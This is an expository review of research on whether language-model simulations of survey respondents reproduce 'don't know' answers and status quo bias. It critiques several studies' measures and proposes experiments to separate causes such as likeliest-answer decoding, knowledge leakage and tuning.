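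This kind of failure can be mistaken for human behaviour. When a reply stops at a length limit, the last questions go unanswered, and real people also say "don't know" more often late in an interview. A chart of missing answers by question number might then look as if the model were simulating tired respondents, even though the length limit caused the gaps.

Some of the missing answers in Pate and colleagues' main results may also be replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before replying, and that text counts towards the limit. Four of the five reasoning models tested gave too few answers in at least two of the four experiments. In early tests, these models had often failed to respond within 1,000 tokens, so the team allowed 2,000, and later 4,000 when it added personas.

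Rupprecht and colleagues add "don't know" answers and invalid output together in their nonresponse rates, so a high rate could mean caution, restrictions or bad formatting. Separate records would avoid this:

| What the model returns | How to record it |
|---|---|
| "Don't know", or a refusal in the persona's own voice | Possible simulated nonresponse |
| A forecast of how many people would say "don't know" | Simulated nonresponse for the group |
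| A neutral or middle option | Substantive answer |
| A statement that an AI has no opinions or can't discuss the subject | Model refusal |
| A cut-off reply, a blank or a value outside the scale | Technical failure |

The entry in the first row is "possible" because a model can decline for reasons unrelated to the persona and still follow the instructions. Rupprecht and colleagues warn that a listed refusal option gives a restricted model a valid way to avoid a sensitive topic. The resulting answer looks the same as one from a persona with no opinion.

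### When to count an abstention as the simulated person's

A single answer doesn't show why the model gave it, so researchers have to look for patterns across many questions and personas. The rate of "don't know" should be high on the questions that leave people unsure and low on the others. Variation by topic alone is not enough, because Qwen2.5-7B's nonresponse also varied a great deal.

How much a simulated person knows should also affect how often the model answers "don't know." A researcher can test this by taking one persona, changing only how closely the person follows politics, and asking about an obscure policy. If the uninterested version doesn't say "don't know" more often, the model is probably not basing that answer on what the person would know. Differences between groups also need checking, for size as well as direction. A simulation that gave "don't know" to everyone in the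 groups most likely to choose it, and to nobody else, would get the direction right but greatly exaggerate the differences.

It also helps to run the questions with no persona. If the model still abstains just as often on the same questions, the abstentions probably come from the model rather than from the persona.

Harmless changes, such as typing errors or moving "don't know" within the list of options, should leave the rate of "don't know" answers roughly the same. Ling and colleagues moved "Unknown" between first, second and third place and saw differences of at most 4.1 points. Rupprecht's team found that position can matter far more. All nine models they tested favoured whichever option came last, which is where researchers usually put "don't know". Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was listed last instead of first. The wording of a persona can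 matter too. When Huang and Lee replaced a dollar income with an income bracket, GPT-5.4-mini's answers about vaccine safety moved further from the human ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved closer.

Suppose that two simulations both match Morris's poll well at first, and a researcher then rewords the personas without changing the facts in them.

| | Trump, "don't know" | Zoning, "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
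| Real respondents | 3% | 29% |
| Simulation 1, original wording | 4% | 27% |
| Simulation 1, reworded | 5% | 24% |
| Simulation 2, original wording | 4% | 27% |
| Simulation 2, reworded | 20% | 8% |

Simulation 2's first result was luck. Nobody could have known that from the original wording alone, where the two simulations are identical.

However, a model that never says "don't know" will pass every test of harmless rewording, so a stable rate is not enough. In Huang and Lee's study, neutral answers remained nearly absent through all their changes to the prompt. The rate of "don't know" answers must also shift in response to changes that affect people's answers, such as openly offering "don't know" as an option. On similar questions, a simulated public should shift about as much as Schuman and Presser's samples did, and mostly among the personas who know least about the subject.

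## Do simulated publics favour leaving things as they are?

In Morris's zoning poll, simulated people wanted to keep the existing rules about as often as real people did (41% versus 43%). The simulation had no undecided respondents and far too many who wanted change. If that error is common, simulated publics will overstate the demand for reform. The other evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

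### What "no change" can mean

Surveys and experiments tend to run together three kinds of answer:

- **Preferring the present policy.** ANES asks whether the federal government should make it harder to buy a gun, make it easier, or "keep these rules about the same". Choosing to keep them is a status quo answer.
- **Taking a default.** An employee who never opens the pension form stays in the plan her employer picked. She may or may not prefer it.
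- **Choosing "no difference".** ANES also asks whether it is better, worse or makes no difference for the family if the man works outside the home and the woman looks after it. "Makes no difference" is a belief about effects, and people who hold it may disagree about whether anything should change.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, for example, puts status quo and middle answers into a single "safe" category.

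Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is the current arrangement. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988 and tested it by giving people different versions of the same choice. In the neutral version neither option is current, while in the others the person already has one of them. If 40% choose an option in the neutral version and 60% choose it when they already have it, presenting it as the current arrangement has raised its share by 20 percentage points.

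Common explanations for favouring the status quo are that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, want to avoid the effort of comparing options, fear regretting a change, or stick with what they have out of inertia. Effort and regret should matter most to people who don't know what they want, so someone who chooses the status quo may be undecided.

Suppose that 35% of the public want to change a policy, 35% want to keep it and 30% have no view. A poll doesn't offer "don't know", and two thirds of the people without a view choose to keep the policy. The poll will report 55% for keeping it and 45% for changing it. A simulation that reproduced only the views people held would report 50% for each. Compared with the poll, it would seem to lean towards change, although its real fault would be that it had no undecided people.

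### An experiment with simulated decisions

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested whether models reproduce status quo bias. They first used a chatbot to run three of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios with 1,100 people. In one, a safety commission divides its budget between cars and highways. In another, an investor chooses between moderate-risk and high-risk shares. In the third, an academic chooses between a prestigious east-coast college and a less prestigious west-coast one that offers a better chance of a permanent post.

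Before the scenario, the chatbot asked either easy questions about everyday preferences or harder ones that needed arithmetic and memory. The harder conversation did not significantly change the bias. After the easy one, people chose as follows:

| Option | When it was the current arrangement | Neutral version | When the other option was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget split 60/40 | 51% | 23% | 14% |
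| Moderate-risk shares | 74% | 73% | 22% |
| College A | 70% | 55% | 53% |

Pilli and Nallur measured the bias with Cohen's *h*, which compares two shares:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The absolute value of *h* is 0 when the two percentages are equal and 3.14 when one is 100% and the other 0%. They report 0.79 for the budget, 0.09 for the investment scenario and 0.47 for the colleges, and conclude that the investment scenario produced no status quo bias. But the table gives 74% and 22% for that scenario, which makes *h* 1.09, the largest of the three.

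The published 0.09 comes from a different comparison, between the 74% who kept moderate-risk shares and the 78% who kept high-risk ones. The budget and college figures also match this comparison of people who stayed put in each version. It doesn't measure status quo bias. If everybody kept whatever they had, the result would be zero. If everybody preferred College A wherever they worked, it would be 3.14. (The investment row could also be mislabelled, since the text says that choices there hardly changed between versions.)

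The researchers then gave each participant's demographics and conversation to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and smaller versions of both, and asked each model to make the same decision. The instructions ranged from "You are a participant in a research study" to an order to be highly susceptible to biases. With the two milder instructions, GPT-4.1 showed a significant effect in the same four of six comparisons as people. GPT-5 matched people less well. Both results depend on the doubtful measure, so they are weak evidence that any model reproduced the bias.

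The size of GPT-4.1's effect is more informative. For the colleges it was about 2.8, compared with about 0.5 for people. With the small-sample correction that reproduces the human figures, 2.8 is the value for 100% against 0%, so the simulated academics must have been unanimous in each version, whereas real people were divided in both. If Pilli and Nallur calculated this figure as they did for people, every simulated academic chose the same college regardless of where they worked, which shows no status quo bias. If they used the usual method, every simulated academic stayed at their current college.

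GPT-4.1 also made little use of what each person had said. It predicted individual decisions with a precision of at most 0.69, and replacing participants' replies with random text lowered the precision only slightly. Pilli and Nallur add that the models may be matching patterns learned from the many published examples of such scenarios.

### From a default to an opinion about policy

Even a clear result from this experiment would be weak evidence about policy opinions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's method works because the researcher randomly chooses which option to label as current, so a difference between the versions must come from the label. In an opinion poll, the present policy is the same for everyone. Many of the 43% who wanted to keep their zoning rules may have liked the rules themselves, rather than favoured them because they were already in place.

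Another difference is that moving to College B means crossing the country, and a sensible person might stay for that reason alone. A respondent gives up nothing by telling a pollster that the zoning rules should change. The budget scenario is closer to a policy question, but it puts the person in charge of the decision and has no option for being unsure.

A pollster could randomly assign which policy respondents are told is the current one, using a rule that few people know. Half the sample would read that a permit costs £20 and the council proposes £30, and the other half would read that it costs £30 and the council proposes £20. If uncertainty drives people towards the current fee, their preference for it should be strongest among those who know least about the subject, and should weaken when the question offers "don't know". Running the same test on personas would show whether simulated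 people keep the current fee for the same reason.

### Agreeing with the question

Some research suggests that models tend to favour whatever a question proposes. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3 answer 16 World Values Survey questions about gender, politics and religion, using personas based on 100 respondents. In one of their methods, the model first wrote five claims about the question for each of the persona's characteristics, such as being female or having little education. It then summarised the claims and used the summaries to answer as the full persona.

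The team hoped that different characteristics would produce conflicting claims, but for half the questions, the claims agreed with the survey question whatever the characteristic. For example, the models produced only claims in favour of the government having the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas.

However, agreeing with a survey question doesn't always mean wanting change. People who agree with another item, that being a housewife is just as fulfilling as working for pay, are defending a traditional arrangement. Where public cameras are already common, supporting them leaves things as they are. The claims were also only an intermediate step. Still, a model that writes the same argument for every kind of person has no obvious way to represent someone who can't decide.

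Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, found a similar lean in models speaking for themselves. They took 107 debates from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, reworded the questions neutrally and had five models pick a side 90 times on each. "Pro" answers outnumbered "con" answers on most issues:

| Model | Issues on which "pro" led |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% |
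| Llama 3.1 405B | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% |

With about a hundred issues, chance alone would usually produce a split between 40% and 60%, so the lean is clear for Llama 3.1 8B and doubtful for Gemini. There is also no human comparison, and the "pro" side may have the better case in more than half of these debates.

A "pro" answer favours change on some issues and continuity on others. It favours change when the proposal is to move Halloween to a Saturday, continuity when the question is whether to keep the American penny, and neither when the question is whether golf is a sport. Llama 3.1 8B chose to keep the penny every time, while seven other models overwhelmingly chose to scrap it. Triedman and Shmatikov don't sort the issues by whether "pro" would change anything, so their totals can't show a preference for reform.

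A model's own opinions are also a poor guide to how it will answer for a persona. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* put its ten questions to GPT-4.1-mini and found an average divergence from human answers of 0.265 without a description of the respondent and 0.090 with the full description. Most of the improvement came from including ideology and party. A lean in the model's own answers might therefore disappear when it plays a committed conservative or liberal, though Yu and colleagues' result suggests that the lean persists on some questions.

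### A bias towards "no"?

People tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports the opposite tendency in language models. Braun tested five models by rewording nine text-classification tasks. For example, a neutral question about whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void" might be reworded as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

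In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes/no question increased answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%. Braun also reports a rise in "no" answers to the "disagree" version for four of the five models, and concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

The "disagree" result depends on an odd comparison. Someone who does not disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid, so "no" should be about as common in that version as "valid" was in the neutral one. Braun compares "no" with "void" instead. In all five models, "no" was less common than "valid" had been.

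The published counts allow a simpler check. A consistent model will answer "yes" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?" for each text, so its average rate of "yes" over the two versions should be 50%.

| Model (English tasks) | "Yes", agree version | "Yes", disagree version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
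| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o leans towards neither. Rejections do increase on the plain yes/no question, but the order of the options may explain part of the increase, because the neutral question always listed the "valid" type of answer first.

All of the texts came from the legal domain, most of the questions had right answers, and no model played a persona. The experiment is therefore more useful as a warning about wording than as evidence about public opinion. A model that leans towards "yes" will appear to support change when asked "Should the city charge drivers?" and the status quo when asked "Should the roads stay free?" Asking half the personas one version and half the other would reveal the lean, and averaging the two results would largely cancel it.

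### Questions that offer the status quo

Survey questions that list the current policy as an option give more direct evidence. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* includes three such ANES questions and reports how much more often simulated respondents chose the main answer favouring change than real respondents did.

| Answer in favour of change | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
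|---|---|---|---|
| Increase spending on help with health insurance | +42 points | +10 points | +20 points |
| Do more about opioid addiction | +30 points | +31 points | +30 points |
| Make it more difficult to buy a gun | −33 points | +9 points | +5 points |

Eight of the nine gaps are positive. On opioids, judging by the figures, almost all simulated people wanted the government to do more, while roughly three in ten real people said that it was doing the right amount or should do less. On health insurance, Llama 3.1 70B gave both "increase" and "decrease" more often than people did, and "no change" less often. That looks like a shortage of status quo answers, whether the alternative is an increase or a decrease.

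On gun control, GPT-4.1-mini's answers diverged from the human answers by only 0.002, so it must have chosen "keep these rules about the same" nearly as often as people did. The model was therefore able to choose a status quo option when the question offered one. The match may be this close because gun control is a familiar and strongly partisan subject.

The other gaps could reflect a lean towards change or a lean to the left, because each answer in the table is also the more liberal one. Separating the two requires questions on which liberals want to keep something and conservatives want to change it, such as a proposal to cut an existing benefit. The study also dropped "don't know" answers from the human data, so the gaps cannot show whether the people missing from "no change" were undecided.

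### When most people say it makes no difference

On the question about men working and women staying at home, real answers clustered on "makes no difference". Only 8% of liberals and 3% of conservatives said the arrangement was worse for the family. The study then changed "Do you think it is better, worse..." to "How would this respondent assess whether it is better, worse...", but kept the three options.

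The rewording moved both Llama models further from the human answers. Llama 3.1 70B had been close, choosing "worse" 5 points too often, but this excess rose to 24 points as "worse" replaced "makes no difference" in some answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the excess grew from 24 to 30 points. GPT-4.1-mini moved closer to the human answers, with its divergence falling from 0.070 to 0.011, though the same rewording made no significant difference when compared against the 2024 ANES.

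Across all ten questions, the rewording brought two of the three models closer to the human answers on average. On this question, though, it made the Llama models take sides when most people had not. Someone who adjusts a prompt to fix one kind of error and checks only the average could miss a new error like this one.

Another version asked about couples who share paid work and housework. People who think the traditional division makes no difference would presumably not see much advantage in sharing either. The published gaps imply that nearly all of GPT-4.1-mini's simulated respondents, and more than nine in ten of Llama 3.1 70B's, called sharing better. These gaps don't measure the models' error, because the human figures come from the original question and, according to the study, reversing it probably changed its meaning. But with the original wording, GPT-4.1-mini's respondents called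 the traditional division "worse" even less often than people did. Whether its simulated public seemed neutral depended on which arrangement the question described.

A follow-up question asking how sure people were would help separate considered "makes no difference" answers from face-saving ones. It would also give simulations a harder target to match than the share of neutral answers.

### Taiwan and referendums

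Taiwan would be a good place to test status quo answers, because the central issue in its politics is whether to move towards independence or unification with China, or keep the present arrangement. Ku and colleagues had language models predict answers to 14 survey questions, but none of the questions offers keeping the present arrangement as an option. The closest question uses a scale from 0 for independence to 10 for unification. Models given a person's other survey answers predicted the exact number 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for a random forest, a statistical model trained on the same survey.

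Two of the three models also spread people more widely along the scale than they really were. They may have moved people away from a crowded midpoint, but the study doesn't report the share at each number. Even with those shares, a 5 could mean supporting the present arrangement, being equally drawn to two options, or not knowing.

The Election Study Center at Taiwan's National Chengchi University has long asked a more useful question. Its options include both keeping the status quo indefinitely and keeping it for now but deciding later. The first is a settled preference, while the second combines a status quo answer with indecision. A simulation that matched the combined total for these options but got the split wrong would misrepresent how open the public was to change.

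None of the studies discussed here simulates a referendum, which would test the same thing against an official result. Most referendums ask voters to choose between a proposal and the present arrangement, and undecided people who vote must choose a side. Researchers would need to simulate many referendums to distinguish a lean towards change from a mistake about one issue. They would also need to include some in which "yes" means no change, as in Chile in 1988, when "yes" would have kept Augusto Pinochet in power. They would have to run each simulation before the vote, since a model's training data may include the results of old referendums, and let personas say that they were undecided or would stay at home. Repeating the simulation during the campaign, alongside ordinary polls, would show whether any personas were undecided and which way they went.

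## Why do models supply opinions that people do not have?

If a researcher takes each persona's most likely answer, "don't know" can disappear from the results even when the model's probabilities are perfect, because it may never be the most likely answer. Experiments have also shown that models give personas answers based on knowledge those personas should not have, and that a persona's attributes predict a model's answers far more strongly than they predict a real person's. But those experiments measured ratings and opinions, so we can only infer that these effects help explain the missing "don't know" answers. Training may also contribute, since models learn from text written mostly by people with something to say, and developers then train them to be helpful. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for them.

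### Taking the most likely answer

Many prompts, including Morris's, ask for the most likely answer. Suppose a public consists of two equal groups, and a model's probabilities for each group are exactly right.

| | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| Group 2 | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| Whole public | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29% |
| Simulation using each person's likeliest answer | 50% | 50% | 0% |
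| Simulation sampling from the probabilities | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29% |

Always choosing the most likely answer leaves nobody undecided, because that answer is "support" for everyone in group 1 and "oppose" for everyone in group 2. Sampling draws each person's answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, which keeps the 29% who are undecided.

Choosing the most likely answer also means that either every persona in a group says "don't know" or none does. Suppose "don't know" became more common in both groups, taking equally from support and opposition. At 39%, group 1 would be split 40/21/39 between support, opposition and "don't know", and every persona in it would still say "support". At 41%, the split would be 39/20/41, and every persona in both groups would say "don't know". The Singapore results for "hard to say" may be an example of this.

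The rule does have a justification. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove that it gives the best chance of matching an individual whose view is unknown. If a share pᵢ of people hold view *i*, and the model gives that answer with probability qᵢ, the chance of a match is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ ≤ p₁

where p₁ is the largest share. The left-hand side is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the model always gives the commonest answer. In group 1, always answering "support" matches 45% of people. Sampling matches only 0.45² + 0.26² + 0.29², or about 35%. A researcher who scores a simulation by how many individuals it gets right will therefore prefer the version with no undecided people.

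Li and colleagues suggest that training itself pushes models towards the most common answer, but their proof doesn't establish this, because the best strategy depends on how training scores an answer. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the text consisted of answers from group 1, the average penalty would be 1.07 for a model with the right probabilities and 2.54 for one that gave 98% probability to "support" and 1% to each of the others. So pretraining rewards matching the spread of answers, as Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. Later training that rewards a single correct answer could have the opposite effect.

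Training a model to predict only the most popular answer to each question can damage its simulation of the public. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) compared three ways of training Llama 2 7B on survey results, and the version that learned only the most popular answers matched the human distributions worst. This experiment does not show that commercial models lost their "don't know" answers in this way.

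Li and colleagues' own test also gives mixed support. It used questions on immigration and abortion, neither of which offered "don't know" as an answer. On immigration, GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models answered as 395 personas. Each model had about a 55% chance of matching a real person, roughly what it would have scored by giving everyone the most common answer. On abortion, GPT-4 had a 49% chance, but would have scored 56% by choosing each group's most common answer. A model's answers can therefore cluster on the wrong option.

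### What sampling does not fix

Sampling can only reproduce the probabilities a model has, and these may be wrong. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the older models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option. In a thousand sampled answers, all the other options together would usually appear fewer than ten times.

Newer models can also put too little probability on "don't know". In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the raw token probabilities of three small open models underestimated options such as "don't know" and "refused", so sampling from them would give too few undecided people. Overall, the raw probabilities were less accurate than assuming every option was equally popular.

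Sampling each answer separately produces unrealistic personas even when the probabilities for each question are correct. Suppose each persona has a 29% chance of answering "don't know" to each of five questions. Only about 2 in 1,000 personas would give that answer all five times. If the same people in a real public answered "don't know" to every question, the figure would be 290 in 1,000.

Morris recorded only final answers, so nobody can tell how much of the 29-point gap on zoning came from asking for the most likely answer. Doudkin's results suggest that other causes were involved.

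### Knowledge the persona should not have

Someone who has never heard of a proposal has little to base an opinion on, but a model simulating that person still has everything it learned about the proposal in training. Knowledge leakage occurs when facts the person could not know affect the simulated answer.

A model's own knowledge is hard to detect when it leaks into a persona's opinions, because opinions have no correct answer that would reveal it. Asking the persona what it knows is not a reliable check, since the same model produces the reply. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by pairing real things with invented ones.

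They chose 178 obscure but real items from six areas: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. Each had either a favourable or an unfavourable documented record. They gave every item an invented twin with a similar-looking name, so psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, had the twin "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any candidate twin that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. Five model endpoints (versions of a model that a company sells access to) from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families then rated the items on a seven-point scale, in 145,560 trials. The measure of leakage was

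gap = rating of the real item − rating of its invented twin

In the most direct condition, the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item. A model that could act on this should rate the real item and its twin about the same. Instead, favourable real items scored 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The gap was positive for all five endpoints, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41, and 72 of the 88 favourable items scored above their twins.

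The personas nevertheless denied knowing the items. In a separate check with 24 real items, Lee and colleagues told personas they had never heard of an item, then asked whether they knew it. At each of two endpoints, none of the 96 replies was yes. A researcher who relied on this check would have concluded that the instruction worked.

Unfavourable items show that two different things may leak. On average, these items scored almost the same as their twins (a gap of 0.08, with an interval that includes zero), but that average combines opposite results.

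| Area and question | Gap for favourable items | Gap for unfavourable items |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals: how safe is it? | +0.29 | −0.57 |
| Brands: how likely are you to buy from this company? | +0.51 | +0.63 |

For chemicals, the ratings followed the documented facts, so personas rated a hazardous substance as more dangerous than its invented counterpart even though they had supposedly heard of neither. For brands, real companies scored higher than invented ones, whatever their record. Recognising a name as real may be enough for the model to raise its rating. This explanation is tentative because Lee and colleagues grouped the areas this way only after seeing the pooled result, and the areas differ in more than the question asked.

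The study has no human baseline. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb because "husk" suggests something natural, and Lee and colleagues accept that clues in the names may explain part of the gap. The effect is also modest. By comparison, personas described as experts and free to use their knowledge rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones.

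The study's analysis also counted only whole-number ratings from 1 to 7, so it can't show whether leakage turns "don't know" into an opinion. This effect is plausible because, on Zaller and Feldman's theory, people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and a model that has learned the standard arguments about zoning always has some available. A direct test would ask people and personas about real and invented items that the people had never heard of, and offer both groups a "don't know" option.

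### Personas that settle too much

A persona's attributes settle a simulated answer much more firmly than they settle a real person's, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. In their European Social Survey study, the attributes explained 70% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, against 19% for people. (The lower model figures given earlier compare the same explained variation with how much people's answers vary.)

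The models relied most on attributes close in meaning to the question. For example, when GPT-5-mini was asked whether the government should reduce income differences, how much the person valued equal treatment and equal opportunities accounted for 67% of the variation in its answers that the persona could explain. For real people, this attribute accounted for 14%, less than their country did.

Removing a persona attribute didn't necessarily make the answers less predictable, as real people's are. When the team withheld only the leading attribute, the second-ranked one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation that the persona explained.

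Over-determination could eliminate "don't know" answers. Whether someone has an opinion depends partly on things a persona leaves out, such as whether the subject came up at work last week, so one of two people with the same profile may be undecided while the other is not. A model that gives both of them the typical opinion for that profile would never produce the undecided one. The study can't confirm this explanation because its published sample prompt offers no "don't know" option, and the models picked a listed option in nearly all of their 420,000 answers.

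When asked how interested they were in politics, 20.1% of real people said "not at all", but only 0.1% of simulated people did. About a third of real people were "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. People with no interest in politics may give many of the "don't know" answers on policy questions, and these simulations included almost no such people.

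Party can have a similar effect to values. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models relied heavily on a persona's party for every issue studied. They found much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately. The models did worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans, whose party and race may suggest different opinions.

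A party label suggests an answer even on subjects many of the party's supporters have never considered. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emulate or Estimate?* that models trained as assistants made groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as different as they really are.

Exaggerating party differences doesn't by itself remove "don't know" answers. If the two groups in the earlier example were twice as far apart, their answers would be 54.5/16.5/29 and 16.5/54.5/29, and sampling would still leave 29% undecided. The exaggeration matters more when the researcher takes each group's most likely answer, because "don't know" would then appear only if it reached about 46% in a group, rather than about 40% without the exaggeration.

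### Text written by people with opinions

People who have no view on zoning seldom write about it, so a model's training text may include little from them. Li and colleagues discuss a related hypothesis, that training text over-represents some opinions because not everyone has the same chance to express their opinions or have them spread. They don't test it, and applying it to people with no opinion is a further inference.

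The indirect evidence concerns accuracy in general. Bang and colleagues measured a simulator by how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate. Across 961 older survey questions, the best of 16 simulators was as accurate as a sample of 23 people. On surveys covering populations with less presence online, such as those in Africa and Latin America, it was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17. The models also made many of the same mistakes. When the best simulator was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang's team thinks the models probably draw on much the same public record and miss the same information.

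Either a shared gap in the training text or similar training methods would produce this pattern. It is also unclear whether the text lacks information about undecided people. Newspapers and polling firms publish "don't know" percentages, and a model could learn from these figures that many people have no view on an obscure policy, even if those people never write about it.

Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could describe variation in a group's answers that it failed to reproduce when answering as one person. This is another reason to doubt that missing text is the explanation, although the finding may not extend to "don't know" answers. Missing text would be a poor explanation if a model described the right share of undecided people but simulated none, and a more plausible one if its descriptions left them out too.

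### Training to be helpful

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give useful replies. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Perhaps raters seldom reward "I don't know", so models learn to give an answer and still do so when they simulate a person. Comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its tuned version should show whether this happens.

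Grief-Albert and colleagues did this for three pairs of open models, using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. The models answered in their own words as individual members of the public, and another model matched each reply to a survey option. Separately, the models described how the whole group would answer. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human results, in percentage points.

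| Model family | Base, individual answers | Tuned, individual answers | Base, described | Tuned, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

The tuned models were much worse at producing individual answers, partly because they kept giving nearly the same reply. But two of the three described the public better than their base versions did, so tuning had not erased their information about it. The base models were not especially accurate either. Assuming that every option was equally popular would have given an average distance of 27.1 points. The base models also made groups too similar, with differences between groups about 70% as large as the real ones.

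This is good evidence that tuned models vary their answers too little, but weaker evidence that tuning was the only cause, because the base models continued an interview transcript while the tuned models followed an instruction to simulate someone. Grief-Albert's team suggests that a tuned model plays an assistant playing the persona, so every answer passes through the same character. They also mention a simpler possibility, that tuning just makes all output less varied. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

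It also can't show what happens to "don't know". The team dropped refusals from the human results and renormalised the rest. They also discarded simulated replies that fitted none of the survey options, which made up between 13% and 21% of replies on average for the three base models. Some of these may have been simulated people saying they weren't sure, and others were probably nonsense. Counting each kind would provide more information without requiring new replies.

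Other comparisons also found that base models match people more closely than tuned models do, but they leave out indecision too. Kang and colleagues found that base models reproduced human replies in dialogue more faithfully than their tuned counterparts. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, the chat version of Llama 2 7B started further from human survey answers than the base version, scoring 0.308 against 0.173 on one set of questions, where lower is better. After both had trained on survey results, they scored 0.109 and 0.106, so the effect of chat tuning was evidently not permanent.

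The evidence on refusal conflicts. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models put less probability on refusing survey questions than base models did, even though developers encourage tuned models not to take sides on contentious issues. But *My Answer is C* (2024) examined the full text of tuned models' replies, not just the probabilities of the answer letters, and found that the models often refused for safety reasons. The Llama 2 chat models generally refused more often than the Mistral models.

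Both results could be right if tuning makes a model more willing to give an opinion as a persona but also more likely to refuse as an assistant when a subject seems sensitive. Tuning also made small models choose "Unknown" more often on Ling and colleagues' logic problems, which complicates this explanation.

Base models are also harder to test. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), they gave far more invalid responses than tuned models, while fewer than 1% of human responses were invalid. Counting every invalid response as "don't know" would make base models seem much more undecided than they were.

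Yu and colleagues attribute their models' tendency to write claims that agree with a survey question, whatever the persona, to RLHF, but this is a conjecture because they didn't test base versions. Suchecki and Florès cite research showing that RLHF makes output less diverse, but add that this doesn't prove it caused the pattern in their own models. Yu and colleagues also found that when a persona's characteristics did produce conflicting claims, the models failed to weigh them and reach the expected answer. In real people, conflicting considerations often lead to unstable or undecided answers.

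Models also tend not to say "I don't know" outside surveys. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) asked 100 people and a range of models to imagine combining letters and shapes, then name the resulting object. For example, a capital D turned on its side with a J attached underneath looks like an umbrella. People gave some form of "I don't know" 54 times, and the models never did. Greater knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The best models outscored people and had less reason to be unsure, but most of the others scored lower than people and still always gave an answer. The study didn't include base versions of the same models, so it doesn't show whether tuning is the cause.

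### A test that would separate the causes

The most useful experiment would ask people and personas the same questions, always offering "don't know" as an option, and change one thing at a time. It would give a matched pair of base and tuned models the same interview-style prompt and record the probability of every option as well as the final answer. Suppose the results for an obscure policy were as follows.

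| Respondents | "Don't know" |
|---|---|
| Real people | 29% |
| Base model, sampled answers | 18% |
| Tuned model, sampled answers | 6% |
| Tuned model, likeliest answers | 0% |

In this invented case, choosing the most likely answer would account for 6 points of the gap and tuning for 12. The other 11 points would be missing even without these two steps, and three further comparisons could help explain them.

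To test for leakage, the researcher would replace the real policy with a similar-sounding invented one, as George Bishop's team did with the Public Affairs Act. People who had never heard of the real policy should be about as unsure of both. If personas of these people answered "don't know" much less often about the real policy, the model's own knowledge would probably be the reason. Running the test with both models would also show whether tuning makes leakage worse.

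A researcher could test for over-determination by describing the same personas in different amounts of detail. The correct rate of "don't know" across the whole sample is 29% however much detail each description contains, because the people are the same. For example, adding each person's interest in politics might show that half of them have a 10% chance of being unsure and the other half a 48% chance, but the average would still be 29%. If the sampled rate fell every time the researcher added an attribute, the extra detail would be making the model overconfident. Adding party last would show how much of the fall was due to party alone.

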